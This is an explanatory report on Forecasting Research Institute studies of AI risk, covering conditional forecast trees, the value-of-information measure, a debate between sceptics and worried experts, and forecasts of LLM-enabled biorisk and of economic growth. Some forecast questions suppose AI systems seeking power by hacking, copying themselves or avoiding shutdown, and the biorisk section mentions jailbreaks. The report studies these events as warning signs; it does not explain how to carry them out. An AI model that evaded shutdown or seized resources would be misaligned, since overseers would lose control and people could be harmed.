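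The others' answers changed too. For the questions resolving by 2030, the correlation between people's scores in the quick round and the main survey was 0.03, or practically zero. The question on deep-learning revenue scored zero for every respondent in the quick round but came second among the 2030 questions in the main survey. Some change is desirable when people think for 20 minutes instead of one, but it means that the quick filter could easily have thrown out good questions.

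Scores for the later questions looked much steadier, with a correlation of 0.99, but this is probably mostly because one person rated the million-deaths question very highly both times. For questions that scored below 1%, the correlations were between 0.1 and 0.4.

None of the differences between individual tree questions in the main survey was statistically significant, so the order of the top five could easily change with another eight people. The comparison between the two sets is more reliable because it pools many ratings, but it still relies on ratings from only seven or eight people, who shared a sceptical view.

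Very small probabilities make these problems worse. A forecaster who moves from 0.1% to 0.2% has doubled her estimate, but few people can tell those two levels of belief apart. Many participants also broke the rules of probability at first by giving answers that implied extinction together with the indicator event was more likely than extinction overall. The survey software flagged these answers and prompted participants to revise them, which made the answers consistent but not necessarily accurate. Participants received a fixed payment, so they had no financial reason to prefer one consistent answer to another.

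Superforecasters' views also changed for reasons outside the tree. Between July 2023 and spring 2024, one superforecaster raised their forecast from 0.1% to 0.4% and another from 1% to 4.2%. FRI thinks events in those months, or working through the combinations, may have caused the increases. Each fourfold increase was larger than the average change that superforecasters predicted for any indicator except disempowerment and a million deaths.

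A practical objection to the method is that it takes a lot of work. FRI held 24 interviews, drafted dozens of detailed questions and ran four rounds of surveys. Experts were willing to suggest events but much less willing to spend hours rating them. McCaslin and colleagues recommend shorter interviews, with only one or two questions drawn from each, and suggest that language models or paid crowds could do some of the drafting and filtering.

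### Questions that nearly contain the answer

The ultimate question itself would get the highest possible score, and a question that nearly repeats it would score almost as high. For example, "Will AI reduce humanity to 10,000 people by 2099?" would score very well but be useless as a warning. FRI guarded against this mainly with the early dates and the 10% rule.

The superforecasters gave the million-deaths event in the top question an average chance of 6%, below the rule's threshold, and said it would multiply the risk of extinction by 23 on average. Nearly any route to extinction by AI before 2050 would involve a million deaths along the way. The event also requires a failure to respond, which a panel of experts has to judge within two years of the deaths. Governments would already know about the danger by the time the panel could confirm the event, so a forecasting question would add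 little to what they had learned from the news.

VOI does not measure how early a warning comes or whether anyone could act on it. A policymaker might reasonably prefer the question on power-seeking, even though it scored only a quarter as much, because it can resolve Yes before anybody is hurt. It covers behaviour such as an AI system hacking, taking control of a bank account or copying itself. Its rank was also the most stable among the later questions when FRI repeatedly resampled the answers.

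### Warning signs and causes

The power-seeking question also shows why a high VOI is a poor guide to what a government should prevent. It asks about developers trying to disable or destroy an AI system after it seeks power. On average, superforecasters judged the risk of extinction to be 2.4 times as high if this happened, and experts 1.4 times. The forecasts rise because a shutdown would reveal that such dangerous systems exist. The shutdown itself is presumably good, and a law against shutting down AI systems would prevent the event but leave the dangerous systems running.

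McCaslin and colleagues note that the links in a tree may be causal but don't have to be, and that FRI's interviewers never asked which ones were. The surveys also did not include interventional forecasts, in which forecasters suppose that someone intervenes to bring the event about.

Disempowerment is a harder case. A frightening incident suggests that AI is dangerous, but it could also reduce the risk by pushing companies and governments to act, as participants in the Metaculus workshop had often argued. On average, the experts said the event would multiply the risk by 1.9, from 17% to about 32%. Will Aldred, who wrote the account of the workshop, asked FRI why they expected an increase.

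The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) replied that only a handful of experts had rated the question, and that they might not expect this kind of incident to provoke a useful reaction. It added that in its debate between sceptics and worried experts, described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried side would have become less worried after a series of incidents that killed many people or did great damage. Many of the same people took part in both studies. Whether a warning raises or lowers a forecast can thus depend on the kind of warning and on how the forecaster expects people to respond. FRI's question did not specify how people would respond, although the expert who suggested it had specified a bad response.

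The reverse mistake is to dismiss a policy because its VOI is low. In the earlier invented example, a pause lowers the chance of AGI by 20 points, yet the conditional forecasts differ by only one point, at 44% and 45%. The VOI of that pause is about 0.006% of the maximum, far below the 0.13% for computing limits. The low score for computing limits may mean that the superforecasters thought such limits would do nothing, but it may just as well mean that they expected limits to be adopted in the more dangerous worlds and to offset part of the danger.

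### The questions since 2024

FRI used the first four events in the table for the Metaculus series it opened in August 2024, and put a matching set of questions on Manifold. It wanted to see whether a larger crowd would agree with the study. It also suspected that such long, technical questions would be less fun to forecast and attract fewer people.

In May 2026, the Manifold market *Conditional on the following events*, which covers the risk of extinction in each case, apparently had two traders. Three of its pairs match the study's questions.

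| Event | Extinction if it happens | Extinction if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative disempowerment before 2030 | 34% | 8% |
| Deep-learning revenue doubles every two years to 2030 | 13% | 5% |
| Shutdown after power-seeking before 2050 | 45% | 13% |

All three events raise the forecast, as they did in the study, but the prices are barely consistent with each other. The overall risk of extinction has to lie between the two figures in each row. It is at most 13% by the second row and at least 13% by the third, so it must be 13%. Allowing for rounding, that is possible only if the revenue is certain to keep doubling and a shutdown is certain not to happen. Nobody is likely to believe both, so the prices are better read as the result of a few small trades than as an independent check on the study.

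Manifold's fourth pair changes the study's top question. Both branches suppose that AI has caused a catastrophe, and they differ in whether the response is insufficient. The prices are 66% if it is and 4% if it isn't. In the study, the alternative to the event included every future with no catastrophe, so the market's version isolates the part of the question that Aldred was asking about. Going by these very thinly traded prices, the outcome depends almost entirely on the response.

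The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has also tried conditional trees on baseball games, where the outcome is known soon enough to check the forecasts. For AI, it describes writing questions as the first stage of a cycle. In a later stage, forecasters estimate which policies would reduce the risk most and what they would cost. *About FRI* now lists conditional policy forecasts among the institute's main activities. Unlike the trees, these forecasts have to address what a policy would cause.

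The AI trees can first be tested in 2030, when several of their questions resolve. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking the participants then for new forecasts of extinction and comparing these with the forecasts they had said they would give. That would show whether people can predict what will change their minds, 70 years before anyone can score the extinction forecasts themselves.

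## Sceptics and worried experts: the search for questions that would change minds

In the conditional-trees study, FRI looked for events that would change one person's forecast. In April and May 2023, it also looked for events that would bring two opposed groups closer together. It recruited 11 people who thought an AI catastrophe very unlikely and 11 who thought it a serious danger, and paid them to argue with each other for eight weeks. In this format, called an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree try to settle in advance what evidence would change each side's mind.

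*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, FRI, March 2024) describes the two groups. The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in an earlier FRI tournament. The worried group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, some of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

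The ultimate question was whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stays below one million or world output stays below $1 trillion a year. At the start, the median sceptic gave this a 0.10% chance and the median worried participant 25%. By the end, these medians were 0.12% and 20%.

In a final survey, each group listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other group had written about itself, so ignorance of the other side's case doesn't explain the gap. Small changes in belief are also common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in one. About 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated.

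### Measuring whether an answer brings people together

Value of information (VOI) measures how much one person expects to learn from an answer. For pairs of people, FRI used a second measure, *value of discrimination* (VOD), which is how much an answer is expected to reduce their disagreement.

Let a and b be two people's forecasts of the catastrophe. Their disagreement is what each would gain, under a logarithmic score, by switching to the other's forecast if the other were right. With D as the measure of change used for VOI, that is

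J(a, b) = D(a, b) + D(b, a)

Write a₁ and b₁ for their forecasts if the indicator event happens, and a₀ and b₀ for their forecasts if it does not. Then

VOD = J(a, b) − [w × J(a₁, b₁) + (1 − w) × J(a₀, b₀)]

The weight w is a compromise between the two people's estimates of how likely the event is. FRI converts each estimate to odds, multiplies the two, takes the square root and converts the result back to a probability. A positive VOD means the two people should expect to disagree less once they know the answer, and a negative VOD means they should expect to disagree more.

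The best short-term question was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves without help, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. METR, formerly called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. FRI illustrates the result with two participants, a sceptic it calls Blake and a member of the worried group it calls Yael.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points |
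|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe, as forecast now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Catastrophe, if METR reports the finding | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Catastrophe, if it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The finding would make both of them more worried, raising Yael's forecast by almost eight points and Blake's by 0.02 points, so the gap between them would widen. Without the finding, Yael's forecast would fall by 3.5 points while Blake's would barely change, and the gap would narrow.

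The compromise chance of the finding is 22.2%. Their disagreement J is 1.135 now, 1.603 after a finding and 0.923 without one, so

VOD = 1.135 − (0.222 × 1.603 + 0.778 × 0.923) = 0.061

This is about 5.3% of the original disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues report 5.35%, presumably from unrounded forecasts, and convert this to a reduction of 1.2 percentage points, apparently by taking 5.35% of the original 22.7-point gap. Averaging the two gaps directly gives 21.7 points, a reduction of one point. On either figure, the most promising question in the study leaves about 95% of this pair's disagreement.

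The one point comes entirely from their different estimates of how likely the finding is. Yael gives it 31.5%, so at the compromise figure of 22.2% she would get good news more often than she expects. If she and Blake had both said 22.2%, with the same current forecasts of catastrophe, the expected gap would have stayed at 22.7 points under the averaging rule. Two coherent forecasters who agree on the chance of an event can't expect its outcome to narrow the gap between their forecasts.

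The two sides must also agree on how the event would change the risk. In an invented example from the report, one person puts the chance of extinction at 1% and another at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% if it did not. They differ only on the chance of that growth, which the first puts at 1% and the second at 44%. Finding out whether it happens would remove 99% of their disagreement.

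Participants forecast whether world output would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. The worried group's median was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%, with no overlap between the groups. But ten of the 22 participants would have raised their forecast of catastrophe after such a year, eight would have lowered it and four would have left it unchanged. Some took explosive growth as a sign that people could control very powerful AI, and others took it as a sign that dangerous AI was close. For the median pair, learning the answer would be expected to increase disagreement by about 5%.

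### The strongest questions for each group

The participants and FRI's staff produced about 250 ideas for indicator questions. FRI turned 33 of these into questions that participants answered in about ten minutes each, and asked for about an hour's work on four more. The first four events in the table had the highest VOI for the worried group, and the next three had the highest VOI for the sceptics. The table also includes the pause for comparison. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row may not satisfy the averaging rule.

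| Event by 2030 | Worried: chance | Risk if it happens | Risk if not | Sceptics: chance | Risk if it happens | Risk if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 32% | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 19% | 2% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| METR or a similar group reports the three abilities | 25% | 25% | 23% | 1% | 1.0% | 0.10% |
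| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 24% | 5% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction by AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 17% | 5% | 1.0% | 0.02% |
| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% | 25% | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% |
| AI deliberately sways a democratic election on its own | 2% | 20% | 21% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 0.10% |
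| Enforced international agreements halt AI research for six months | 5% | 9% | 22% | 3% | 0.09% | 0.10% |

Each group would learn most from a change of mind among people it already trusts. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated such a change as a sign that persuasive new evidence had appeared. That is reasonable, but a change of mind makes a poor warning, because whatever persuaded the researchers or the superforecasters would be more important. Neither group puts much trust in the people the other group trusts. Of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers, seven would not have changed their forecast at all.

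The answer to that question is therefore likely to widen the gap between the groups. Riley, a worried participant at 30%, would fall to 15% if the researchers became less worried and rise to about 34% if they did not. Claire, a sceptic at 0.0000001%, would not change her forecast. Both think the researchers will probably not change their minds, so the expected disagreement grows by 10%.

The pause also has a negative VOD, for much the same reason. It would lower the worried group's median forecast from 22% to 9% and barely change the sceptics'. This fall is in the opposite direction to Claude Opus 5's forecasts about a pause and an AI disaster. It may be weaker support for a pause than it appears, because the report says that most participants seemed to consider everything an event would reveal about the world, instead of isolating its effect. An enforced international agreement would reveal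 that rival governments could cooperate on AI, which would be good news even if the six-month pause itself achieved nothing.

Some popular topics would have done little to change minds. The worried group gave an 80% chance that by 2030 the US government would require AI systems to be tested before deployment, and the sceptics gave 10%. This is one of the study's widest gaps over a near-term event, yet the median person in each group would not have changed their forecast of catastrophe whatever the outcome. American economic growth averaging 4% a year to 2030 was equally uninformative. In *adversarial collab*, FRI's public data set for the study, a sceptic called Eve put the chance of catastrophe at 3%. Eve saw a 15% chance of a cyberattack that killed or injured at least 100 people, and would have stayed at 3% if it had happened.

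### Why 2030 settles so little

This is partly because someone who puts catastrophe at 0.1% can't also think she is likely to become much more worried. Under the averaging rule, she can give at most a 10% chance to any news that would raise her forecast to 1%. The median sceptic gave the METR finding a 1% chance and would have raised her forecast of catastrophe to 1% if it came, so the sceptics contribute little to the expected convergence. Most of it comes from the worried group becoming less worried if nothing alarming happens.

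Participants also imagined different scenarios for the same question. One sceptic thought a model might only barely pass METR's tests, and that people would respond with better safeguards. Some of the worried group said a positive finding would reassure them, because evaluators would have caught the problem in time. Others thought it would mean that dangerous AI was coming sooner. These reactions roughly cancel out, so the group's median after a positive finding is still 25%.

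The conditional forecasts were unstable. One question concerned two separate events in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people by 2030. When the worried group spent ten minutes answering, their median forecast of catastrophe after such events was 37%. When FRI asked them to think for about an hour, the median was 17%, lower than their forecast if the events never happened. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. With 11 people on each side, FRI could not reliably distinguish many of the questions from each other. Even if the questions were clearly settled in 2030, a catastrophe could still happen in the following 70 years.

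The two groups' forecasts were closer over longer periods. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. FRI also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a collapse in human well-being.

| When one of the bad outcomes happens | Worried | Sceptics |
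|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

Much of the dispute is therefore about timing. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The sceptics expected slow progress in robotics, slow adoption, and a long tail of tasks that still needed people. The agreement at the bottom of the table is weaker than it looks, because it depends on adding milder outcomes to extinction and nobody has shown any skill at forecasting over a thousand years. The sceptics' medians for the three periods also sum to about 40%, not 30%.

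### Different trees for the same outcome

A different explanation is that the two groups were answering the wrong questions. Molly Hickman argues in *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, an essay on work with Rajashree Agrawal, that people who disagree often think with different "primitives", the basic concepts they use to build a picture of the world. Hickman co-wrote FRI's report and uses it as her example of the usual method, in which everyone answers the same conditional questions and researchers compare which events matter to whom.

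She imagines two people, Arjun and Bernice. Arjun has a single concept of institutional competence, so two questions about how governments handle a crisis are nearly the same question to him. Bernice thinks about each crisis separately. To illustrate what a shared list would miss, using invented numbers, suppose an AI-assisted cyberattack and an AI-assisted disease outbreak both occur, and each person gives governments a 50% chance of handling each one badly. Arjun's tree has one fork, because he thinks governments will handle both well or both badly, while Bernice's has two independent forks.

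| Crises handled badly | Arjun: chance | Arjun: risk of catastrophe | Bernice: chance | Bernice: risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 4% | 25% | 2% |
| One | 0% | – | 50% | 6% |
| Both | 50% | 16% | 25% | 26% |

Both forecasters put the overall risk at 10%. They would raise it to 16% if governments mishandled the cyberattack and lower it to 4% if governments handled it well, and they would give the same two answers about the outbreak. They therefore agree completely when asked about one crisis at a time. But their forecasts would differ by ten percentage points if governments mishandled both crises, and Arjun would have to abandon his tree if governments mishandled only one.

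Hickman's remedy is for each person to forecast on the other's tree. Arjun would have to put 0% on Bernice's middle row, and they could then discuss whether governments are competent in general or only at particular tasks.

Participants in FRI's study suggested many of the questions themselves, but Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that they never asked for forecasts conditional on several events at once, which is where Arjun and Bernice differ. One worried participant, Teshi, described a similar split between the real groups. Sceptics listed the things that must all go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplied the probabilities to get a small chance of extinction, while the worried group listed the things that must all go right for humanity to survive and got a small chance of survival. Asking about any one step would not reveal this difference.

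There is little evidence yet that exchanging trees works. Hickman and Agrawal tried part of the approach at a small forecasting event in 2023, but they compared the quality of indicator questions and did not test whether people who disagreed came to understand each other.

### Do the extinction forecasts mean anything?

All of these calculations start from a forecast of catastrophe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no such forecast has a sound basis. They published the essay in 2024 and reissued it in 2026, saying that the estimates had not become more rigorous since.

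The essay argues that a forecaster can justify a probability to a doubter only by citing past cases, a trusted theory or personal judgement. Insurers have records of past car accidents, and astronomers can calculate the odds of an asteroid impact because the system is purely physical. Extinction by AI has no comparable past cases, and no theory gives the odds of building a superintelligent system or losing control of it. That leaves personal judgement, which the essay says governments should not use to justify costly restrictions on people who reasonably reject it.

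*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes a related point with a six-sided die. One side certainly has a star and three others may have one, so the chance of rolling a star could be anywhere from 1/6 to 4/6. A single number would hide how much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing which sides have stars. CSET prefers methods that report both ends of the range.

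A defender of FRI's study can reply that questions about 2030 can be checked. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably accept this point, since they support quantified forecasting in general and Narayanan advises FRI's expert panel on AI. The METR question would be a fairly sharp test if it resolved Yes, because the worried group's median probability for that result was 25% and the sceptics' was 1%. A No would favour the sceptics only slightly, since the corresponding probabilities were 75% and 99%.

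But the reply defends only part of the calculation. In 2030 FRI can check the probabilities people gave the METR finding, and whether they revised their forecasts as they had said they would. It can't check whether Yael was right to move to 30.5%. A group could predict every event of the 2020s correctly and still be wrong about what those events imply for 2100. The objection therefore holds against using 20% or 0.12% as a measured risk in a cost-benefit calculation, but it is weaker against using the forecasts to find out why people disagree. Some sceptics also thought the policy conclusion did not depend on the number. One wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same response as a 25% chance.

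Most of the questions stay open until 2030, and there seems to be no published ruling on any of them. By October 2026, no two of the major powers named in the war question had declared war on each other, and no international agreement had halted AI research. Other events are harder to verify. For example, one of the sceptics' stronger questions, reused from the conditional-trees study with a 2030 deadline, was about shutting down a power-seeking AI system, which a company might not announce.

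FRI's earlier tournament gives a hint about short-run accuracy. Superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. The experts were closer, but both groups' forecasts were too late. Most of those experts were not in the worried group of 2023.

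FRI's researchers published a peer-reviewed account of the study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), but there seems to be no later survey showing whether the 22 participants have changed their forecasts as they said they would. The only evidence comes from the study's eight weeks, and it is discouraging. The worried participants had often said that particular AI policies would hardly change their forecasts. Yet of the six who became less worried during the project, three gave the response of governments and the public to AI risk as a reason. One of those three lowered their forecast from 60% to 30%.

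## Forecasts of risk with and without safeguards

In a 2025 study of AI and biological weapons, FRI asked about the effect of policies differently than in its adversarial collaboration. Forecasters assumed that AI had a dangerous ability, then estimated the risk with two safeguards in place.

The panel for FRI's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* consisted of 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. According to the paper, this was the largest study so far of expert opinion on how AI might enable the use of bioweapons. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers at think tanks, and 27 of them reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory work.

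### Baseline, capability, safeguards

Participants first forecast the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then forecast the same risk under each of 13 scenarios about the abilities of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind AI chatbots. In one scenario, an LLM matches the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

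Another scenario supposes that AI has enabled some share of non-experts, either 10% or 50%, to synthesize living influenza virus. FRI added two safeguards to this one:

- *Protected models.* Developers of frontier models have to keep the weights private, so that nobody can download a model and alter it. They also have to guard against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules.
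- *Screened orders.* Major economies require companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA to check their customers and look for suspicious orders.

| What the forecaster assumes | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No particular scenario (the baseline) | 0.3% |
| An LLM matches the top team on the VCT | 1.5% |
| AI has enabled 50% of non-experts to synthesize influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with both safeguards | 0.4% |

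The influenza scenario adds 0.95 percentage points to the baseline risk, and the two safeguards together remove 0.85 points of that increase. The safeguards also brought the forecast close to the baseline when AI had enabled only 10% of non-experts. FRI describes the superforecasters' results as similar. By contrast, superforecasters and AI experts in the conditional-trees study differed by a factor of nearly 70 on the risk of extinction.

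The rise to 1.5% and the fall to 0.4% in the abstract of the full paper, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, come from different scenarios. The 1.5% is for the virology test and the 0.4% is for the influenza scenario, so the effect of the safeguards should be measured as a fall from 1.25% to 0.4%.

Another method gives an estimate of similar size. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines historical cases, expert judgement and the frequency of comparable events in a simple model. If AI let an extra 10% of science and engineering undergraduates synthesize a virus as complex as influenza, and also gave significant results in a study of operational risk, the yearly chance that a lone terrorist causes an epidemic might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. The report equates this with about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which implies an average of nearly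 two million deaths per epidemic.

The value of the safeguards depends on how many people an epidemic would kill. If it killed 100,000, FRI's minimum, cutting the annual risk by 0.85 percentage points would save an expected 850 lives a year. If it killed two million, the same cut would save an expected 17,000. Neither calculation includes the cost of the safeguards.

### What the nested design holds fixed

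A simple comparison of risk forecasts with and without compulsory screening would be confounded by AI's capability, because governments are more likely to require screening once AI has become dangerous. FRI's design holds AI's capability constant across both forecasts, so the adoption of safeguards is no longer a sign of how capable AI has become.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza. Both safeguards are in place in 80% of the futures where AI has this capability and in 5% of those where it doesn't. If AI has the capability, the risk of an epidemic is 1.25% without the safeguards and 0.4% with them, as in the study. If it doesn't, the risk is 0.3% without them and 0.2% with them. A pair of forecasts conditioned only on the safeguards would give a risk of 0.36% with them and 0.35% without, which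 makes them look useless. A forecaster who first assumes the capability gets 0.4% with the safeguards and 1.25% without.

But other differences can affect the forecast. A government that makes screening compulsory may also spend more on disease surveillance and vaccines. If the experts pictured such a government, part of the fall to 0.4% is due to those other measures. Legislators may instead act only after an attempted attack, which would show that somebody wants to cause an epidemic and so make screening look less effective than it is.

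The capability in the scenario is also hard to separate from the first safeguard. If protection against jailbreaks works, an AI system will refuse to help, and fewer than half of non-experts will succeed. A forecaster could read the 50% as the share who would succeed with an unprotected model, or as the share who succeed despite the protection. On the second reading, that safeguard has already largely failed, and most of any reduction in risk has to come from screening. Two people who agree about everything else could give different forecasts because they read the 50% differently.

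The 1.25% may also understate the risk with no safeguards, because the experts may have given the safeguards some chance of existing anyway. If they gave the two a 20% chance, the averaging rule implies a risk of 1.46% without both, and the true benefit would be larger than the published gap. The 0.4% also partly depends on no developer having released the weights of such a model before the rule about private weights began, since a model that people have already downloaded can't be recalled.

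The screening condition is stricter than current US practice. In GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*, scientists and AI specialists ask US legislators to require screening for both orders and the equipment that makes DNA. *AIxBio = Big Promise + New Risks*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes a newer US policy that covers only researchers with federal grants. An attacker is unlikely to depend on a federal grant, so this policy is a poor substitute for the one in FRI's scenario.

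### A condition that came true early

Most participants did not expect an LLM to match the top virology team until after 2030. FRI and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, then ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the team by April 2025, within months of the survey. FRI thinks AI has probably met another of the 13 conditions, strong performance on long-form questions about creating biological threats.

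*AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that individual virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, while o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of them within those specialties. Outscoring most individuals is easier than matching the best of five teams, so FRI needed a separate comparison with teams to know whether its condition was met.

In the simplest case, a forecaster who learns that a condition has come true replaces her old forecast with the one she gave for that branch. The median expert would move from 0.3% to 1.5%. But this rule applies only if she learns nothing else relevant, and real events always come with other details. The condition came true at least five years earlier than most participants expected, which suggests that other dangerous abilities may also come early. FRI had already allowed for much of that surprise, because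 its scenario placed the result in the first quarter of 2026. If the score rises without any sign that novices can do more in a laboratory, however, she may conclude that the test is a weaker warning than she thought.

A forecaster may also be tempted to question the link between the test result and the risk because the revision is so large. Suppose she held both medians, 0.3% overall and 1.5% after the test result. The averaging rule implies that she gave the result at most a 20% chance of happening by early 2026. When it happens, she has to multiply her forecast by five. If she decides instead that the test doesn't matter much, she may be right, but she is rejecting her earlier conditional forecast.

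The outcome in 2028 will probably not show which forecast was better. A 1.5% forecast implies a 98.5% chance of no epidemic, and a 0.3% forecast implies a 99.7% chance, so both would score almost equally well if no epidemic occurred.

### Forecasts before and after a laboratory trial

FRI's later survey gives some evidence on how people respond to results. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe a randomized trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. For eight weeks, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to reconstructing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use LLMs from mid-2025, some with biosecurity safeguards removed. The main outcome was the share who completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless type of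 virus.

Before the results came in, FRI asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them.

| | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two actual results was not statistically significant. The percentages correspond to about five successes in one group and four in the other, too few to rule out that LLMs doubled a novice's chances. But the LLM group's result was far below the 27% that the median forecaster expected. The trial provides little evidence about the more capable models released since.

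The same 77 people forecast the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does at least $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. That range is a reason to treat small differences between medians with caution.

This 0.3% is surprising given the earlier study. Active Site first approached FRI in August 2025, so the new panel made its forecasts at least four months after o3 had matched the virologists. If the earlier experts' conditional forecast were a good guide, the new median should have been closer to 1.5%, or higher, since the new question also counts outbreaks that are costly but less deadly, yet it was the same as the old baseline. The comparison is loose because the panels had different members and some of the new one may not have known about the virology result, but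 there is no sign that passing the test raised forecasts fivefold.

The trial allows a better comparison because FRI asked the same people twice. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 learned the result and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

That is the direction their conditional answers implied. FRI had also asked them to forecast the risk given different results from a 2026 repeat of the trial with newer models. The median forecast was 0.3% if 5% of the LLM group succeeded. It was 0.7% if 25% succeeded and the internet-only group stayed at 5%, and 1.3% if 50% of the LLM group succeeded. People who thought that more success meant more danger therefore became slightly less worried when the success rate was lower than they had expected.

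The size of the change is harder to reconcile with these answers. Before the trial, the median forecaster expected 27% of the LLM group to succeed, yet the starting forecast of risk was only 0.3%. For a hypothetical repeat in which 25% succeeded, the forecast was 0.7%. This may be partly because a fivefold advantage for LLM users is more alarming than the roughly twofold advantage that forecasters had expected from the original trial. A jump from 5% to 25% in a year would also suggest very rapid progress. But some of the answers may have been inconsistent.

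The trial results may not account for the whole fall. At the second survey, participants also saw each other's forecasts, and Parry and colleagues report that opinions moved closer together. The 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately also lowered their median, from 0.18% to 0.10%.

A good score on the VCT shows that a model can give useful advice. The trial is a step closer to an epidemic because it tests whether novices can act on such advice in a laboratory. Forecasters expected the VCT result years later than it came and overestimated the success of the LLM group in the laboratory. The VCT would give a government an earlier signal to tighten safeguards, but the trial is better evidence of what people can do. The panel expected the success rate with LLMs to rise only to 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat.

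### Economic growth if AI progress is rapid

The biological studies condition their forecasts on particular AI abilities. FRI's researchers have also published forecasts that depend on the overall pace of AI progress. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed academic economists, employees of frontier AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public. Respondents made forecasts for the US economy, both overall and under three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030.

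| Scenario | Research | Software | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Reviews a field as well as a capable PhD student | Does half of the freelance jobs that take a person a day | Unload dishwashers in some homes |
| Moderate | Runs laboratories that rapidly improve solar cells | Does almost all freelance jobs that take five days | Wash dishes as fast as people |
| Rapid | Cuts years of research to months or days | Surpasses all freelance engineers | Help in any home or factory |

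In these scenarios, AI counts as having an ability only if it is as cheap and reliable as a person. The scenarios describe what AI can do but not how widely people use it, so a forecaster can combine rapid progress with slow adoption. Because she chooses the scenario that fits best overall, the slow one has to cover any future with even less progress.

The median respondent in every group expected the economy to grow by 2.5% a year, above the usual official and private forecasts of about 2%. In the rapid scenario, experts expected growth of around 4% and economists expected 3.5%. The experts also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attributed about half of that decline, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI.

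These are large changes, but the American economy also grew at such rates after the Second World War. They are far smaller than the explosive growth (above 15% in a year) that participants in FRI's adversarial collaboration disagreed about.

The difference between 4% and 2.5% understates how much these forecasters expect the pace of AI to matter, because the 2.5% includes some chance of rapid progress. For example, if that chance were 20%, growth in all other futures would have to average about 2.1%, and the gap would be 1.9 points instead of 1.5. This calculation is rough because medians need not average in this way.

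Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about whether it will arrive, so learning the pace of AI would not settle most of the disagreement. Suppose two economists both give rapid progress a 20% chance and expect 2% growth otherwise, but one expects 3% growth in the rapid scenario and the other 8%. Their overall forecasts differ by one percentage point, but would differ by five if they learned that progress was rapid. In the survey, economists' forecasts were likewise fairly close together overall and much more spread out for the rapid scenario.

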